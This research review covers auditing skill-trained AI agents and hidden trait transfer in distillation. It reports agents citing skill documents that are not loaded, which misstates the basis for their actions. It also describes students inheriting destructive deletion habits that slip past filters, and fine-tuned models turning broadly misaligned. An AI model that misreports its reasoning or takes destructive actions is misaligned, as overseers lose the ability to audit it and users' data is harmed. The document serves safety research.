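Telling the teacher to follow the skill without mentioning it raised the rate of references to the skill from 38.9% to 51.9% on 1,000 ALFWorld tasks. In some of the new references, the teacher reminded itself that its instructions told it not to mention the skill. Developers remove that instruction along with the skill before training, so these sentences refer to an instruction that is missing from the training data.

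Later reinforcement learning didn't solve the problem either. After 60 further updates that rewarded only success on ALFWorld and WebShop, the models did better at the tasks but kept 69% to 86% of their earlier rate of unsupported references. An agent that bought the right product received the same reward whether or not it cited a missing guide.

The problem was much rarer with SKILL0, which uses reinforcement learning from the start. When Liu, He and colleagues ran SKILL0 on ALFWorld, the finished model made such references in 2.9% of runs. In SIRI, the step that copies skill-guided behavior leaves out the agent's reasoning, so it shouldn't teach the model to make these references, but He and colleagues did not report a rate.

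### Finding the sentences and masking them

Having a large model read every training run is costly. For 2,281 puzzle runs, Kimi's audit came to about $1,200. Liu, He and colleagues instead built a small detector that checks each sentence using the model that is about to be trained. It starts from how much more probable the skill made each token:

$$\Delta_t = \log p(\text{token } t \mid \text{with the skill}) - \log p(\text{token } t \mid \text{without the skill}).$$

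Suppose, for illustration, that a word has a probability of 0.20 with the skill in context and 0.01 without it. Then $\Delta_t = \log 20 \approx 3.0$. A word that is equally likely either way gets zero. The detector averages $\Delta_t$ over the sentence and also takes the highest average over any four consecutive tokens, which helps it catch a short phrase such as "according to the skill" inside a long sentence.

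These differences are not enough, because a skill also makes sensible plans more probable. For example, "I should check the container" may score high without citing anything. The detector therefore also uses the model's internal representation of the sentence, which carries information about its meaning. A simple classifier combines the three inputs. It was trained on sentences that Kimi had labelled both with and without seeing the skill.

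On ALFWorld and WebShop, the detector found 83% to 96% of the references that had lost their source, and 79% to 86% of the sentences it flagged were real cases. It did worse on the puzzles, where, with the 4B model, just over half of the flagged sentences were real cases.

A plain word search does much worse, so it may be a poor way to check an archive. Liu, He and colleagues tried a list of words that have many ordinary uses, such as "skill", "guide", "protocol" and "strategy", on separate WebShop runs from the 4B model. The list caught 14% of the real cases, and only 2.5% of the sentences it flagged were real cases.

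Masking sets the loss weight of a flagged sentence to zero, so the sentence stays in the training input but the model no longer learns to write it. Masking reduced unsupported references by 72.5% to 94.6%, with no statistically significant change in success in any of the six settings. In the 4B models, it affected at most 1.21% of the tokens the model would otherwise have learned to produce. Masking about as many randomly chosen sentences on WebShop left the rate of unsupported references at 49.4%, so the improvement came from choosing the right sentences. Each result comes from a single training run, but the reductions are large and appear in every setting.

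Liu, He and colleagues also had Kimi rewrite the flagged passages so that they made sense without the skill. Rewriting worked about as well as masking in most settings, but on WebShop the 4B model still made unsupported references in 13.2% of runs, compared with 3.4% after masking.

### Misleading citations can also be clues

Liu, He and colleagues argue that an agent is harder to audit when it cites a skill that isn't loaded, because it misstates the basis for its actions. For example, a code-review agent might write, "Per the review policy, I checked for hardcoded secrets," when no policy is loaded. A person reading the log might find version 1.1.0 of the policy in the company's files, conclude that it was in force during the review, and edit it expecting the next review to change. An agent that recalls absent rules may also keep following them when its visible instructions ask for something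 else.

The same sentence can also help an auditor, because it is evidence that the model once trained on runs with guidance in view. Liu, He and colleagues did not test this inference. In 500 WebShop tasks, the 4B model made unsupported references in 230 runs after ordinary training, compared with 3 for the untrained model. If the developer's archive no longer mentions any skill, a pattern like that would be a good reason to ask what had been removed. After masking, the count was 17, so an auditor with a smaller sample could easily miss the pattern.

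How much the clue reveals depends on what the agent cites. On ALFWorld, most of the unsupported references were names of strategies, such as "Destination First Policy", that occur only in the skill. An auditor who still had the old skill files could search them for the name and might find the exact document. On the puzzles, most were to "the guidance" or something similarly vague, which shows that a document existed but not which one.

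Even citing a policy by name wouldn't prove that the document caused the action. In the published puzzle example, models trained on masked or rewritten runs also created solve.py, but without citing anything. A model that cites nothing may still have trained on a skill.

A developer can preserve the clue without leaving the model with misleading habits, because masking keeps the sentences in the training text while the model learns not to produce them. The developer would need to save the full text and the list of masked sentences. For the 4B model on WebShop, that list has 893 entries, and Kimi's labels confirm that 705 of them refer to the removed skill. The list would therefore also serve as a rough index of where the agent said it was using a skill. Rewriting changes the text itself, so the archive would also need the original version.

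### Leaving the skill in the training examples

Training worked badly when Liu, Ai and colleagues left the skill in SkillCore's source recordings, which is the simplest way to keep the archive informative. The smaller model called skills it was supposed to have internalized in 44.5% of tasks, compared with 2.6% when it trained on edited recordings. Its score rose by only 0.42 points instead of 1.23, and the larger model's score fell by 0.37. The agent's call to load the skill is a training target in the unedited recordings, so the model learned to make that call even though the skill document was unavailable during testing.

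Liu, He and colleagues also tested putting the skill in the prompt, so that the agent didn't have to call it. Removing the skill before training still gave success rates 3.8 to 8.0 points higher than keeping it, though the two WebShop differences could be due to chance. But keeping the skill nearly eliminated unsupported references, which appeared in at most 2.2% of runs.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *AutoMaster*. In their system, an AI agent writes skills for a teacher model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview, and selects 512 of the teacher's runs to train a smaller student. The skills are in the teacher's system prompt, and the student never receives them at test time. On command-line, web-search and software-engineering tasks, students trained with the skills still in the prompt scored 2.15 to 4.01 points higher than students trained on the same runs without them. Some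 of these differences are no bigger than the variation between test runs of the same model, and each comes from a single training run per condition. But students trained with the skills scored higher in all six comparisons, across three kinds of task and two model sizes.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the visible instructions help the student learn when a rule applies. That wouldn't explain why removing the skill helped in the other study, where it was also in the prompt. The choice of teacher might explain the difference. Liu, He and colleagues trained each model on its own output, which would already have been probable with the skill in the prompt, so keeping the skill there left little to learn. A stronger teacher's output is unfamiliar to the student with or without the skill. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

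A developer who uses a separate teacher may therefore be able to keep the skill without losing performance, and the archive would then contain the exact text that guided each run. AutoMaster also links each student's test results to its checkpoint, its training set and the skills behind it. Chen and colleagues did not report how often their students cite a skill that isn't there. The low rate that Liu, He and colleagues measured may not hold when the targets are another model's sentences.

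## Testing whether a skill document still describes the model

Checking whether an archived skill document still describes the model requires testing the model without the document. Wang and colleagues did this in *Beyond Gain*, and an auditor can borrow most of their method. Public hubs hold up to about 100,000 skill documents, and the paper's practical aim was to let a hub retire a document for a given model, meaning stop offering it to that model, once the model no longer needs it. Wang and colleagues call a skill internalized when the model can do without the document, even if nobody deliberately trained the skill into it.

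### Scoring a model with and without the document

Each test needs a task that depends on the document. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash read each skill document and wrote a task with a hidden marking scheme, usually of about ten items. The task stated what the agent should produce but left out what the document teaches, such as an exact parameter value or a required order of steps. The model under test then attempted the task several times with the document and several times without it, and a judge model marked every attempt.

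Some items are generic and don't test the skill, because any competent attempt passes them. Checking that the output file exists is one example. Wang and colleagues counted only capability items, which require information that is in the document and that a competent engineer could not reliably supply without it. For the code-review skill, posting a review would be a generic item, while sorting the findings under the document's own four headings would be a capability item.

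Let $m$ be the number of capability items and $k$ the number of attempts each way. Write $u_r$ for the number of items that the model passes in its $r$-th attempt without the document, and $a_r$ for the number that it passes in its $r$-th attempt with the document. The unaided score $U$ and the aided score $A$ are the shares passed over all attempts:

$$U = \frac{u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_k}{k \times m}, \qquad A = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_k}{k \times m}.$$

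Suppose a task has eight capability items (the numbers are invented). If three unaided attempts pass 6, 7 and 5 of them, then $U = 18/24 = 0.75$. If three aided attempts pass 8, 7 and 8, then $A = 23/24 \approx 0.96$, so the gain, $A - U$, is about 0.21.

Wang and colleagues released 1,251 skills with tasks and scores for four models: Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Qwen3.6-27B was both the main test subject and the judge, but grading its own work seems to have done little to distort the results. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash regraded 444 of the unaided attempts, it gave the same retirement verdict for 91.4% of them, and the disagreements were split about equally between the two directions.

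### Two skills with the same gain

Wang and colleagues count scores of 0.7 and above as high and scores below 0.4 as low. If the aided score is high and the unaided score is low, the skill works but the model still needs the document. If both are high, the model has internalized the skill. If both are low, the skill is uncovered, because the model fails even with the document.

Suppose one skill scores 0.95 both with and without its document, and another scores 0.05 both ways. A hub should retire the first document and repair the second, but the gain is zero in each case, so a rule based only on the gain must treat them alike. If the hub retires skills with zero gain, it wrongly certifies that the model can do the second task, and if it keeps them, it fails to retire the first document. Wang and colleagues' proof uses this argument, which also covers ratios and any other measure that takes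 the same value whenever the two scores are equal.

More attempts don't help, because the problem isn't noise. Suppose a rule retires a skill when its two pass rates differ by less than 0.10, and that one skill has a 0.95 chance of passing each attempt both ways, while the other has a 0.05 chance. The rule retires either skill about 75% of the time with three attempts each way, and more than 99% of the time with 100. The extra data only make the rule more consistent in treating a complete success and a complete failure alike.

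For Qwen3.6-27B, 82 skills had perfect scores in both conditions and 18 had zero in both. Published rules are often based only on the gain, including those that SKILL0 and SKILLC use to withdraw skills during training. The table shows what several rules would remove from the 844 skills in the main analysis.

| Retire the skill if | Share of all skills retired | Share of uncovered skills removed | Share of internalized skills removed |
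|---|---|---|---|
| the gain is below 0 | 9.4% | 12.3% | 10.7% |
| the gain is 0 or below | 25.0% | 53.4% | 45.4% |
| the gain is within 0.10 of zero | 27.8% | 57.5% | 61.3% |
| the unaided score is at least 0.8 | 26.4% | 0% | 77.1% |

The zero in the last row is true by definition, since an uncovered skill has an unaided score below 0.4. For a fairer comparison, Wang and colleagues took 124 skills with two tasks each and used one task to classify the skill and the other to decide whether to retire it. The rule based on a gain near zero retired 45% of the uncovered skills, and the rule based on the unaided score retired 14%. Both percentages are based on only 29 decisions, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

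A third rule, which retires a skill only when the gain is near zero and the aided score is at least 0.7, did at least as well, retiring 7% of the uncovered skills in the same comparison. The gain is therefore usable if someone also checks how high the scores are. If a developer's records show only a gain of zero, an auditor can't tell whether the model has mastered the skill or can't do the task at all.

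### High scores on tasks that do not need the skill

A model can also score well because the task was easy. To guard against this, Wang and colleagues trust a high unaided score only if the document helps at least one other model on the same task. With $A_w$ and $U_w$ as the scores of another model $w$, the condition is

$$\max_w (A_w - U_w) > 0.1.$$

The validity gate checks whether another model improves when it reads the skill document. If it does, the document must contain something useful for the task. A model that scores well without the document presumably has that knowledge already.

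Of the 1,165 tasks with usable scores, 844 (72.4%) passed the gate. The pass rate was only 52.6% among the 424 tasks where the gate mattered most, those on which Qwen3.6-27B scored at least 0.8 unaided. For nearly half of these apparent successes, the document gave none of the other three models a clear benefit.

Many of these tasks probably tested general competence. One marking scheme, for example, required a TypeScript file to avoid the catch-all type "any". The skill document contains this rule, but the model follows it anyway because it is routine practice. A task can also fail the gate because all four models have learned something specialized. The gate can't distinguish these two cases, so a skill that fails it gets no verdict.

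The planted-key test for code review might well fail, since capable models probably catch leaked keys without the document. A better test would use a convention that models don't follow by default.

### How much one task can show

Repeating a task gave similar results, with a reliability of 0.90 for the average of three attempts (1 means perfectly repeatable scores). Switching to a different task for the same skill lowered the reliability to 0.41.

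The verdicts were also unstable between two tasks for the same skill. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.42 for the rule based on the unaided score and 0.23 for the rule based on the gain. The unaided score is probably the more reliable guide, but the margin is uncertain because the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.01 to 0.38. Even a kappa of 0.42 is too low to base an audit finding on one task.

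It is therefore better to add tasks than attempts. Three tasks with one attempt each would misclassify an estimated 11.4% of skills, compared with 16.1% for one task attempted three times. The number of tasks needed depends on how far the skill's true score is from the cut-off. If that distance is $\Delta$ and the acceptable error rate is 10%, then with one attempt per task

$$n \ge \frac{1.28^2 \times (0.053 + 0.036)}{\Delta^2},$$

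where 0.053 is the variance between tasks and 0.036 the variance between attempts. A skill 0.2 away from the cut-off needs four tasks and one 0.3 away needs two. At a distance of 0.1 the formula gives 15, which few developers would run for every skill.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether retiring skills lowers performance, using SkillsBench, a public benchmark whose tasks come with skill documents. They built a separate test for each skill, used the results to choose which documents to delete, and then reran 81 benchmark tasks without them. The rule based on the unaided score retired 18 documents, and the average score rose by 0.2 points, well within the noise. A rule based on the gain in complete passes retired 31, and the average fell by 0.6 points, also within the noise. Deleting every document lowered the average by 19.1 points.

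The benchmark therefore didn't show that one rule is safer, though the basis for their decisions was very different. For 28 of the 31 documents that the gain rule retired, no attempt with or without the document had passed every item. Because the rule counted partial success as failure, every attempt in both conditions was a failure, and the document appeared to make no difference.

### Verdicts differ between models

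Wang and colleagues gave the same tasks to all four models. The verdict on whether to retire a skill differed between two models for 14% to 23% of skills, depending on the pair. Repeating one model's attempts changed its verdict for only 5% to 9% of skills. The four verdicts were not all the same for 37% of skills.

Stronger models sometimes lacked knowledge that weaker ones had. Differences in overall strength explained 0.4% of the variation in unaided scores, while the specific pairing of model and skill explained 15%. Another model still needed 19% to 32% of the documents that a rule would retire for one model.

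Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B are releases of the same size from one model family, so they are the closest thing in the data to a product update. Wang and colleagues don't report a separate figure for this pair, but their range covers every pair, so the verdict must have changed for at least 14% of skills. A company that upgrades from one to the other therefore can't carry its test results over. The share of uncovered skills was 8.6% for Qwen3.6-27B and 12.8% for the later release. This is a little surprising, because the task-writing process had screened out tasks that were easy for Qwen3.6-27B, which should have made it look worse.

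These are still finished releases, and nobody has published how performance on each skill changed during the training between them. An auditor needs to know how quickly a result can go out of date when a company keeps fine-tuning the model.

### Skills after further training

Experiments that train a model on one skill after another differ widely on how well earlier skills survive. *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* reports the most extreme result, that old skills can vanish within a few training steps. The researchers used TaskBench, a benchmark in which the model turns a request into a structured plan of tool calls. They divided its 100 skills into five families and trained a model on one family at a time. A plan counts only if every tool name, argument and connection is correct.

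After training on the language and speech family, models produced correct plans for 77% to 84% of 408 test requests. In the next training stage, which covered retrieval skills, the language and speech score fell to zero by step 8 with supervised fine-tuning and by step 6 with GRPO. With SKILL0, the drop to zero took 10 steps in the main experiment and 18 with a smaller model.

Slower training only delayed the collapse. In one supervised run with a very low learning rate, the model still scored 79.4% on the old family at step 30 but zero at step 35. An accurate test report from step 30 would have been out of date five steps, or 40 training examples, later.

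Part of the skills remained. At a checkpoint that failed all 408 requests, adding the exact names of the right tools to the prompt brought the score back to 69.9%. The names reveal part of the answer, but an untrained model given the same names scored zero, so the trained model must have retained much of what it had learned about building the plans. Wrong names from the same family brought the score to only 6.9%, and a description of the skill didn't help.

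The scoring may overstate how complete the collapse was. The tool names are arbitrary labels that the model has to recall, and in the published example the label includes the name of the skill family. If a little training on retrieval skills makes the model write retrieval labels for everything, every old plan would be scored as wrong. That would also explain why supplying the right labels helped so much. In other tasks the loss can be partial, since a code-review agent can lose a habit and still get some reviews right.

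Longer training caused more damage. With the smaller SKILL0 model, the researchers also put the full skill description (the card) back into the prompt after later training stages. The table shows the percentage of correct plans for language and speech.

| Checkpoint | Without the skill card | With the skill card | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| after training on language and speech | 83.3 | 83.1 | −0.2 |
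| after the next family | 0 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| after the family following that | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gain is practically zero in both the first and the last row. Under a rule based on the gain, the card would count as no longer needed in both cases, even though the model can't do the task at all by the last checkpoint. SKILLC never brings back a retired skill, so the procedure Lin and colleagues describe would not catch a later loss of this kind.

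Forgetting was much milder in experiments with agents that act in an environment. In *TSRL*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on either WebShop (online shopping) or ALFWorld (household chores), and then on the other. The numbers are success rates in percent.

| First task | Second task | Method for the second task | First task, before | First task, after | Second task, after |
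|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | ALFWorld | supervised fine-tuning | 64.3 | 29.4 | 64.2 |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | GRPO | 64.3 | 65.0 | 78.0 |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | supervised, then GRPO | 64.3 | 58.7 | 84.3 |
| ALFWorld | WebShop | supervised fine-tuning | 74.4 | 69.3 | 18.3 |
| ALFWorld | WebShop | GRPO | 74.4 | 74.2 | 70.0 |
| ALFWorld | WebShop | supervised, then GRPO | 74.4 | 70.3 | 60.2 |

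Supervised training on household chores cut the shopping agent's success by more than half, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, left it unchanged. The order of training also mattered, since the household agent lost only about 5 points when it learned shopping from demonstrations. Fu and colleagues argue that supervised training pulls the model toward the demonstrator's behavior wherever the two differ, whereas reinforcement learning mostly adjusts what the model already does.

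That can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO erased the TaskBench skills in six steps. The agent's surroundings probably also matter. A shopping or household agent sees a search page or a kitchen and can work out what kind of task it has, while the TaskBench model sees only the request. Nobody has compared the two settings directly.

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also reports "minimal upstream forgetting" when agents were trained on several environments in turn with reinforcement learning. But after training only on BabyAI, a simple grid world, the 7-billion-parameter model's WebShop score dropped from 28.6 to 10.3, while the 3-billion-parameter model's rose from 15.3 to 28.4. It would be hard to predict from any log that the same training would hurt an unrelated skill in one model and improve it in the other.

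Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into new training. On TaskBench, when training included 100 examples from each earlier family, the model averaged 69.3% or 66.4% across all five families, depending on the training order. After direct training without old examples, it scored zero on every earlier family. A provenance log should therefore record whether later training included old examples, although only a test can show whether they prevented forgetting.

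### Passing a task without following the procedure

Most of these experiments, like the tests in SKILL0 and SKILLC, measure whether the agent succeeded, not whether it followed the document. Capability items test this somewhat better, because many of them check a specific convention from the document. But a model can pass them in other ways, and passing most of them doesn't show that it follows the rest.

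One travel-planning task in SkillsBench requires that particular functions from the skill appear in the agent's record of tool calls. An agent that met 10 of the 11 requirements without using those functions would score zero. Wang and colleagues reasonably excluded this task because a hub's operators want to know whether users can do without the document. For an auditor, it is one of the more useful tasks in the benchmark, because it would show whether the agent plans trips the way the developer's records describe.

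The code-review skill needs a similar check. Suppose the auditor submits a change with no leaked keys. A good review and a careless one may both end in approval, so the auditor can't tell from the result whether the agent looked for keys. The record of tool calls would show whether it searched the diff for "password" and "api_key", as the skill document describes. If the agent only read the diff, the auditor can record that the outcome was right but the document was wrong about the method.

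Even if the agent runs the search in all 40 test reviews, its true failure rate could be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence.

### A test record for each checkpoint

The results above suggest keeping a dated test record for every checkpoint a company releases. The table shows what such a record might contain for the code-review model after fine-tuning on short, friendly replies. All the entries are invented.

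| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | checkpoint C, identified by content hash, no adapter |
| Agent software | version, settings, available tools and turn limit |
| Skill document | version 1.1.0, identified by content hash |
| Training since the last test | supervised fine-tuning on friendly replies, 2,000 steps, no old examples |
| Tasks | four, written together and kept out of training |
| Without the document | every item in 12 attempts, average 0.62 |
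| With the document | every item in 12 attempts, average 0.91 |
| Largest gain for another model | 0.35, so the tasks pass the validity gate |
| Judge | model and version, with a sample that a person rechecked |
| Procedure | searched for leaked keys in 7 of 12 attempts |

The scores with and without the document have to be reported separately, because a gain of 0.29 alone would not show how high either score is. The item-by-item results show which parts of the document are out of date, which the average alone cannot show. An average of 0.62 could mean that the agent forgets a little of everything or that it has stopped doing one particular check.

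Using the same tasks at every checkpoint makes changes easier to detect because task difficulty stays constant. Suppose checkpoint B had an unaided score of 0.90. If the variance between attempts that Wang and colleagues measured is the only source of noise, the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is about 0.15 for one task with three attempts and 0.08 for four tasks with three attempts each. A drop from 0.90 to 0.62 is therefore fairly clear with four tasks but doubtful with one. Wang and colleagues also estimate that testing a new model on existing tasks costs 61% less than starting again, because the tasks and the other models' results are already available.

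The developer should compare individual tasks as well as averages. *SEAGym* (2026), a test environment for agents that revise themselves, runs every saved version of an agent on the same 80 tasks. An agent's final score can be higher than its first even though it can no longer solve some tasks it used to solve. The researchers decided that one version's drop was not ordinary forgetting, because the updates could also alter the software around the model. Without a record of that software, a developer might attribute a failure to the weights when a broken tool caused it.

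The record should include the judge's version because changing the judge alone can change the scores. Claude Opus 5.5 rechecked 99 items close to the retirement cut-off in Wang and colleagues' data and found that the evidence didn't support 9% of the full marks it could assess. The record should also include a few tasks for skills that were meant to stay in files, since training can make the model stop loading those files.

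For small updates, a developer could rerun a few tasks per skill and run the full set only for releases. The TaskBench collapse within 40 examples suggests that the size of an update is a poor guide to whether it needs testing.

The score with the document also shows whether the company could restore the skill by loading the document again. *Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement for Agentic LLMs* (2025) proposes keeping tested skills outside the model as a fallback in case its behavior drifts, and retesting them periodically. For the invented checkpoint C, reloading the document would recover most of the lost performance. For the TaskBench model in the last row, the archived skill card was still accurate, but putting it back in the prompt no longer helped.

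## Experiments in which an accurate description of the data missed what the model learned

The tests for drift start from a skill document, so the auditor knows which behavior to look for. Training data can also teach a model something that no document mentions. In two lines of experiments, carefully reading the archived data would not have been enough to find it. The data could be described accurately in one sentence, but the trained model behaved in ways that nobody would have expected from that sentence.

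### Numbers that carry a preference for owls

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data unrelated to the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported it in a preprint in July 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026. They used a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) to make GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, prefer owls, and had this teacher produce only numbers. They then trained a student model on the numbers. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student mentioned the teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60% of the time when prompted, versus 12% for a student whose teacher had no favorite.

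The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. In another version, the teacher was misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful or hostile answers. Its student also gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the animal experiment on models whose weights are public. In a typical prompt, the teacher must continue "378, 232, 489, 550" with more three-digit numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and the student trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers without seeing the teacher's system prompt. An auditor could read all 10,000 and correctly report that they continue number sequences.

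### Why the base model matters

Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student were the same model. They also proved that one should expect the transfer when the teacher is a fine-tuned version of the student, according to the summary of their theorem in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026).

A simplified case gives the intuition. Let the student start from weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher have weights $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a small change that made it prefer owls. The same change slightly shifts the teacher's answers to number prompts, by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how sensitive those answers are to each weight. If the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between its answers and the teacher's, its weights change by

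$$s = \eta\, J^\top J \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \cdot s = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The product $\Delta \cdot s$ shows whether the student moved in the teacher's direction. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever $\Delta$ affects the numbers. A student that imitates the numbers therefore moves partly toward the weights that produce the preference for owls. The argument doesn't apply to an unrelated model, where the same change to the weights would have different effects.

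This covers only one small step and doesn't predict how strong the trait will become. The owl teacher also differed from its student only in its prompt, not in its weights. Similar reasoning may still hold because, in earlier work summarized in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), such a prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and the student learns a vector pointing in a similar direction.

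### The effect is real but fragile

Nief and colleagues found that the transfer depends heavily on how the student trains. With LoRA adapters, it was usually strongest at a medium rank (the rank sets the adapter's size), and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. The system prompt also mattered. A Qwen student whose teacher preferred wolves named them in 50.4% of answers when it had Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing. With an empty system prompt in testing, the rate was 12.9%, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. They saw no transfer in Llama 3.1.

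Their conclusion that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA seems too strong. Hu and colleagues produced it in Llama models by adding 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, and by training only the embedding matrix (the table that turns tokens into vectors), which doesn't involve LoRA. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method OpenAI doesn't publish. The fragility is partly bad news for auditors, because a test that omits the product's usual system prompt could miss a trait that users will see.

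### What a language model finds when it reads the numbers

Hu and colleagues tried to recover the teacher's prompt from the data. In one approach, GPT-5.4-mini was given examples from the dataset and a score for each earlier guess, and it proposed prompts that might explain the examples. It never named the teacher's favorite animal in 20 runs. For the data from a cat-loving teacher, one of its guesses began "You are a strict numeric puzzle solver", which is a fair description of the data.

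The paper's own method, SALVE, named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. It uses gradient descent on the model that generated the data to find a sequence of vectors that, in place of the system prompt, makes the data as probable as possible. The model then puts those vectors into words. This can work because, on average, no other system prompt fits the data as well as the one that produced them, so the numbers contain the information even though a reader can't recognize it.

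SALVE also identified the teacher's preferred animal in data from Llama models, even though the students trained on those data had barely changed. A correct identification therefore shows what the data contain, not what a given model learned from them. SALVE was much less reliable when the researchers created the teacher's preference by altering its activations instead of its prompt. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* instead identifies acquired traits from the student's LoRA update, without using the training data.

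### Agents that learned to delete from harmless plans

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports a version with agents, which is closer to a skill archive. Dang, Xie and Younis fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks where the right answer was to delete something, then used it as a teacher to write 400 short plans for harmless tasks such as generating reports. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove" or "wipe". One of the remaining plans reads, "Use the generate_report() tool to record the load test results."

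The researchers trained a student with the same base model on the surviving plans. They then gave it 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which it could delete something or take a milder action. In a separate test with working tools, it could investigate before acting. For comparison, they trained other students on plans from harmless teachers, one of which had learned the same 150 tasks with every destructive tool replaced by a reversible one.

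| Model | Chose a destructive action first, plan only | Chose a destructive action first, working tools | Destroyed something by the end, working tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the reversible teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deletion teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

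Part of the rise in the plan-only test occurred because training on short plans taught all the students, including those of harmless teachers, to commit to an action at once. When the agents could investigate first, the students of harmless teachers chose destructive actions about as rarely as the untrained model, while the deletion teacher's student chose them in a quarter of episodes.

The size of the effect is uncertain, since three training runs gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% in the plan-only test. When a language model reviewed the filtered plans for any hint of deletion, it removed only 1 of 1,200, and the average after retraining was still 41.8%. The student wasn't copying visible choices, because the actions in the deletion teacher's plans were milder on average than those in the reversible teacher's. Dang and colleagues could not identify what carried the bias. The teacher and student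 may not need to share a base model, since a Qwen student's average rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, but one of its three runs fell well below the starting rate.

A judge model can pass a trait to a student through reinforcement learning, even though the student writes its own training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had students write invented words or numbers, which a judge model with a favorite animal scored. In 17 of 46 usable combinations of student, judge, text type and animals, the student's preference shifted reliably toward the judge's animal. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of two animals' names by several percent, and they hardly affected which animal the students named. Still, the archive of such a run would contain only the student's harmless text and its scores.

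### Insecure code and hostile answers about other subjects

In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature* after a first report in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which the user asks for ordinary help and the assistant replies with code that has a security flaw, without mentioning it. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets everyone on the machine change the copy.

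The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code, asserting for example that AIs should enslave humans. The original model never gave misaligned answers to these questions. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code after changing the conversation so that the user explicitly asked for flawed code, for example for educational purposes. These models did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code. They hypothesize that the assistant's apparent intent matters, not just the content of its replies. "Six thousand examples of insecure code" accurately describes both insecure-code datasets, but only the one in which the user hadn't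 asked for flawed code made models broadly misaligned.

Other groups have reproduced the result by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports tips, at rates of up to 40%. They used Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Most of this training data is at least partly synthetic. One follow-up found that at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure to produce the result, and that a little further training on harmless examples notably reduced the problem. Betley and colleagues caution that their test questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

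One of their experiments resembles the way developers remove skill documents. They told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue number sequences, and left the instruction out of the training data. Models trained on the 14,927 sequences gave misaligned answers, especially when the questions had the same format as the training data. A reader of the sequences might have become suspicious, because numbers such as 666 and 911 came up often.

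### When the model trains on its own skill-guided runs

Developers who train a skill into a model often follow nearly the same steps. Liu, He and colleagues, for example, trained each model on its own successful runs with the skill removed. The condition for subliminal transfer can hold in this kind of training. The model could then learn any change the skill document made to its behavior, including changes that the document's author never intended and that don't appear in the runs. If the code-review document also made the agent less willing to ask questions, for instance, the model might learn this reluctance from runs in which there was nothing to ask.

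This is an inference, because neither Cloud and colleagues nor Betley and colleagues trained skill documents into an agent. An ordinary skill is also probably a weaker influence than a prompt designed to create an obsession.

The insecure-code control suggests another untested risk. Suppose a skill has an agent write vulnerable programs for a security course. If the developer removes the skill document from the training examples, and the users' requests don't mention the course, the data will look much like the 6,000 tasks that made GPT-4o misaligned. An auditor could find the reason for the flaws in the archived document, but the model would be trained without it.

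### What a log of the generating model adds

An archive could still help an auditor who can't find the trait in the text, if it logs which model generated each trajectory. If the log showed that teacher and student share a base model, the auditor would know of the risk and could test the teacher. Dang and colleagues similarly recommend that developers test both models on ambiguous tasks and treat the history of distillation as part of an agent's safety case. For reinforcement learning, Kim and Choi's results suggest logging the judge model too.

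The log should also record how many runs each filter rejected. In Dang and colleagues' main experiment, the filter removed 39% to 84% of the deletion teacher's plans and at most 3 of 400 from each harmless teacher. Anyone who saw those numbers would have had reason to question the deletion teacher, even if the surviving plans looked clean. With larger models, the filter kept most of the plans and the bias still transferred, so a low rejection rate doesn't show that a teacher is harmless.

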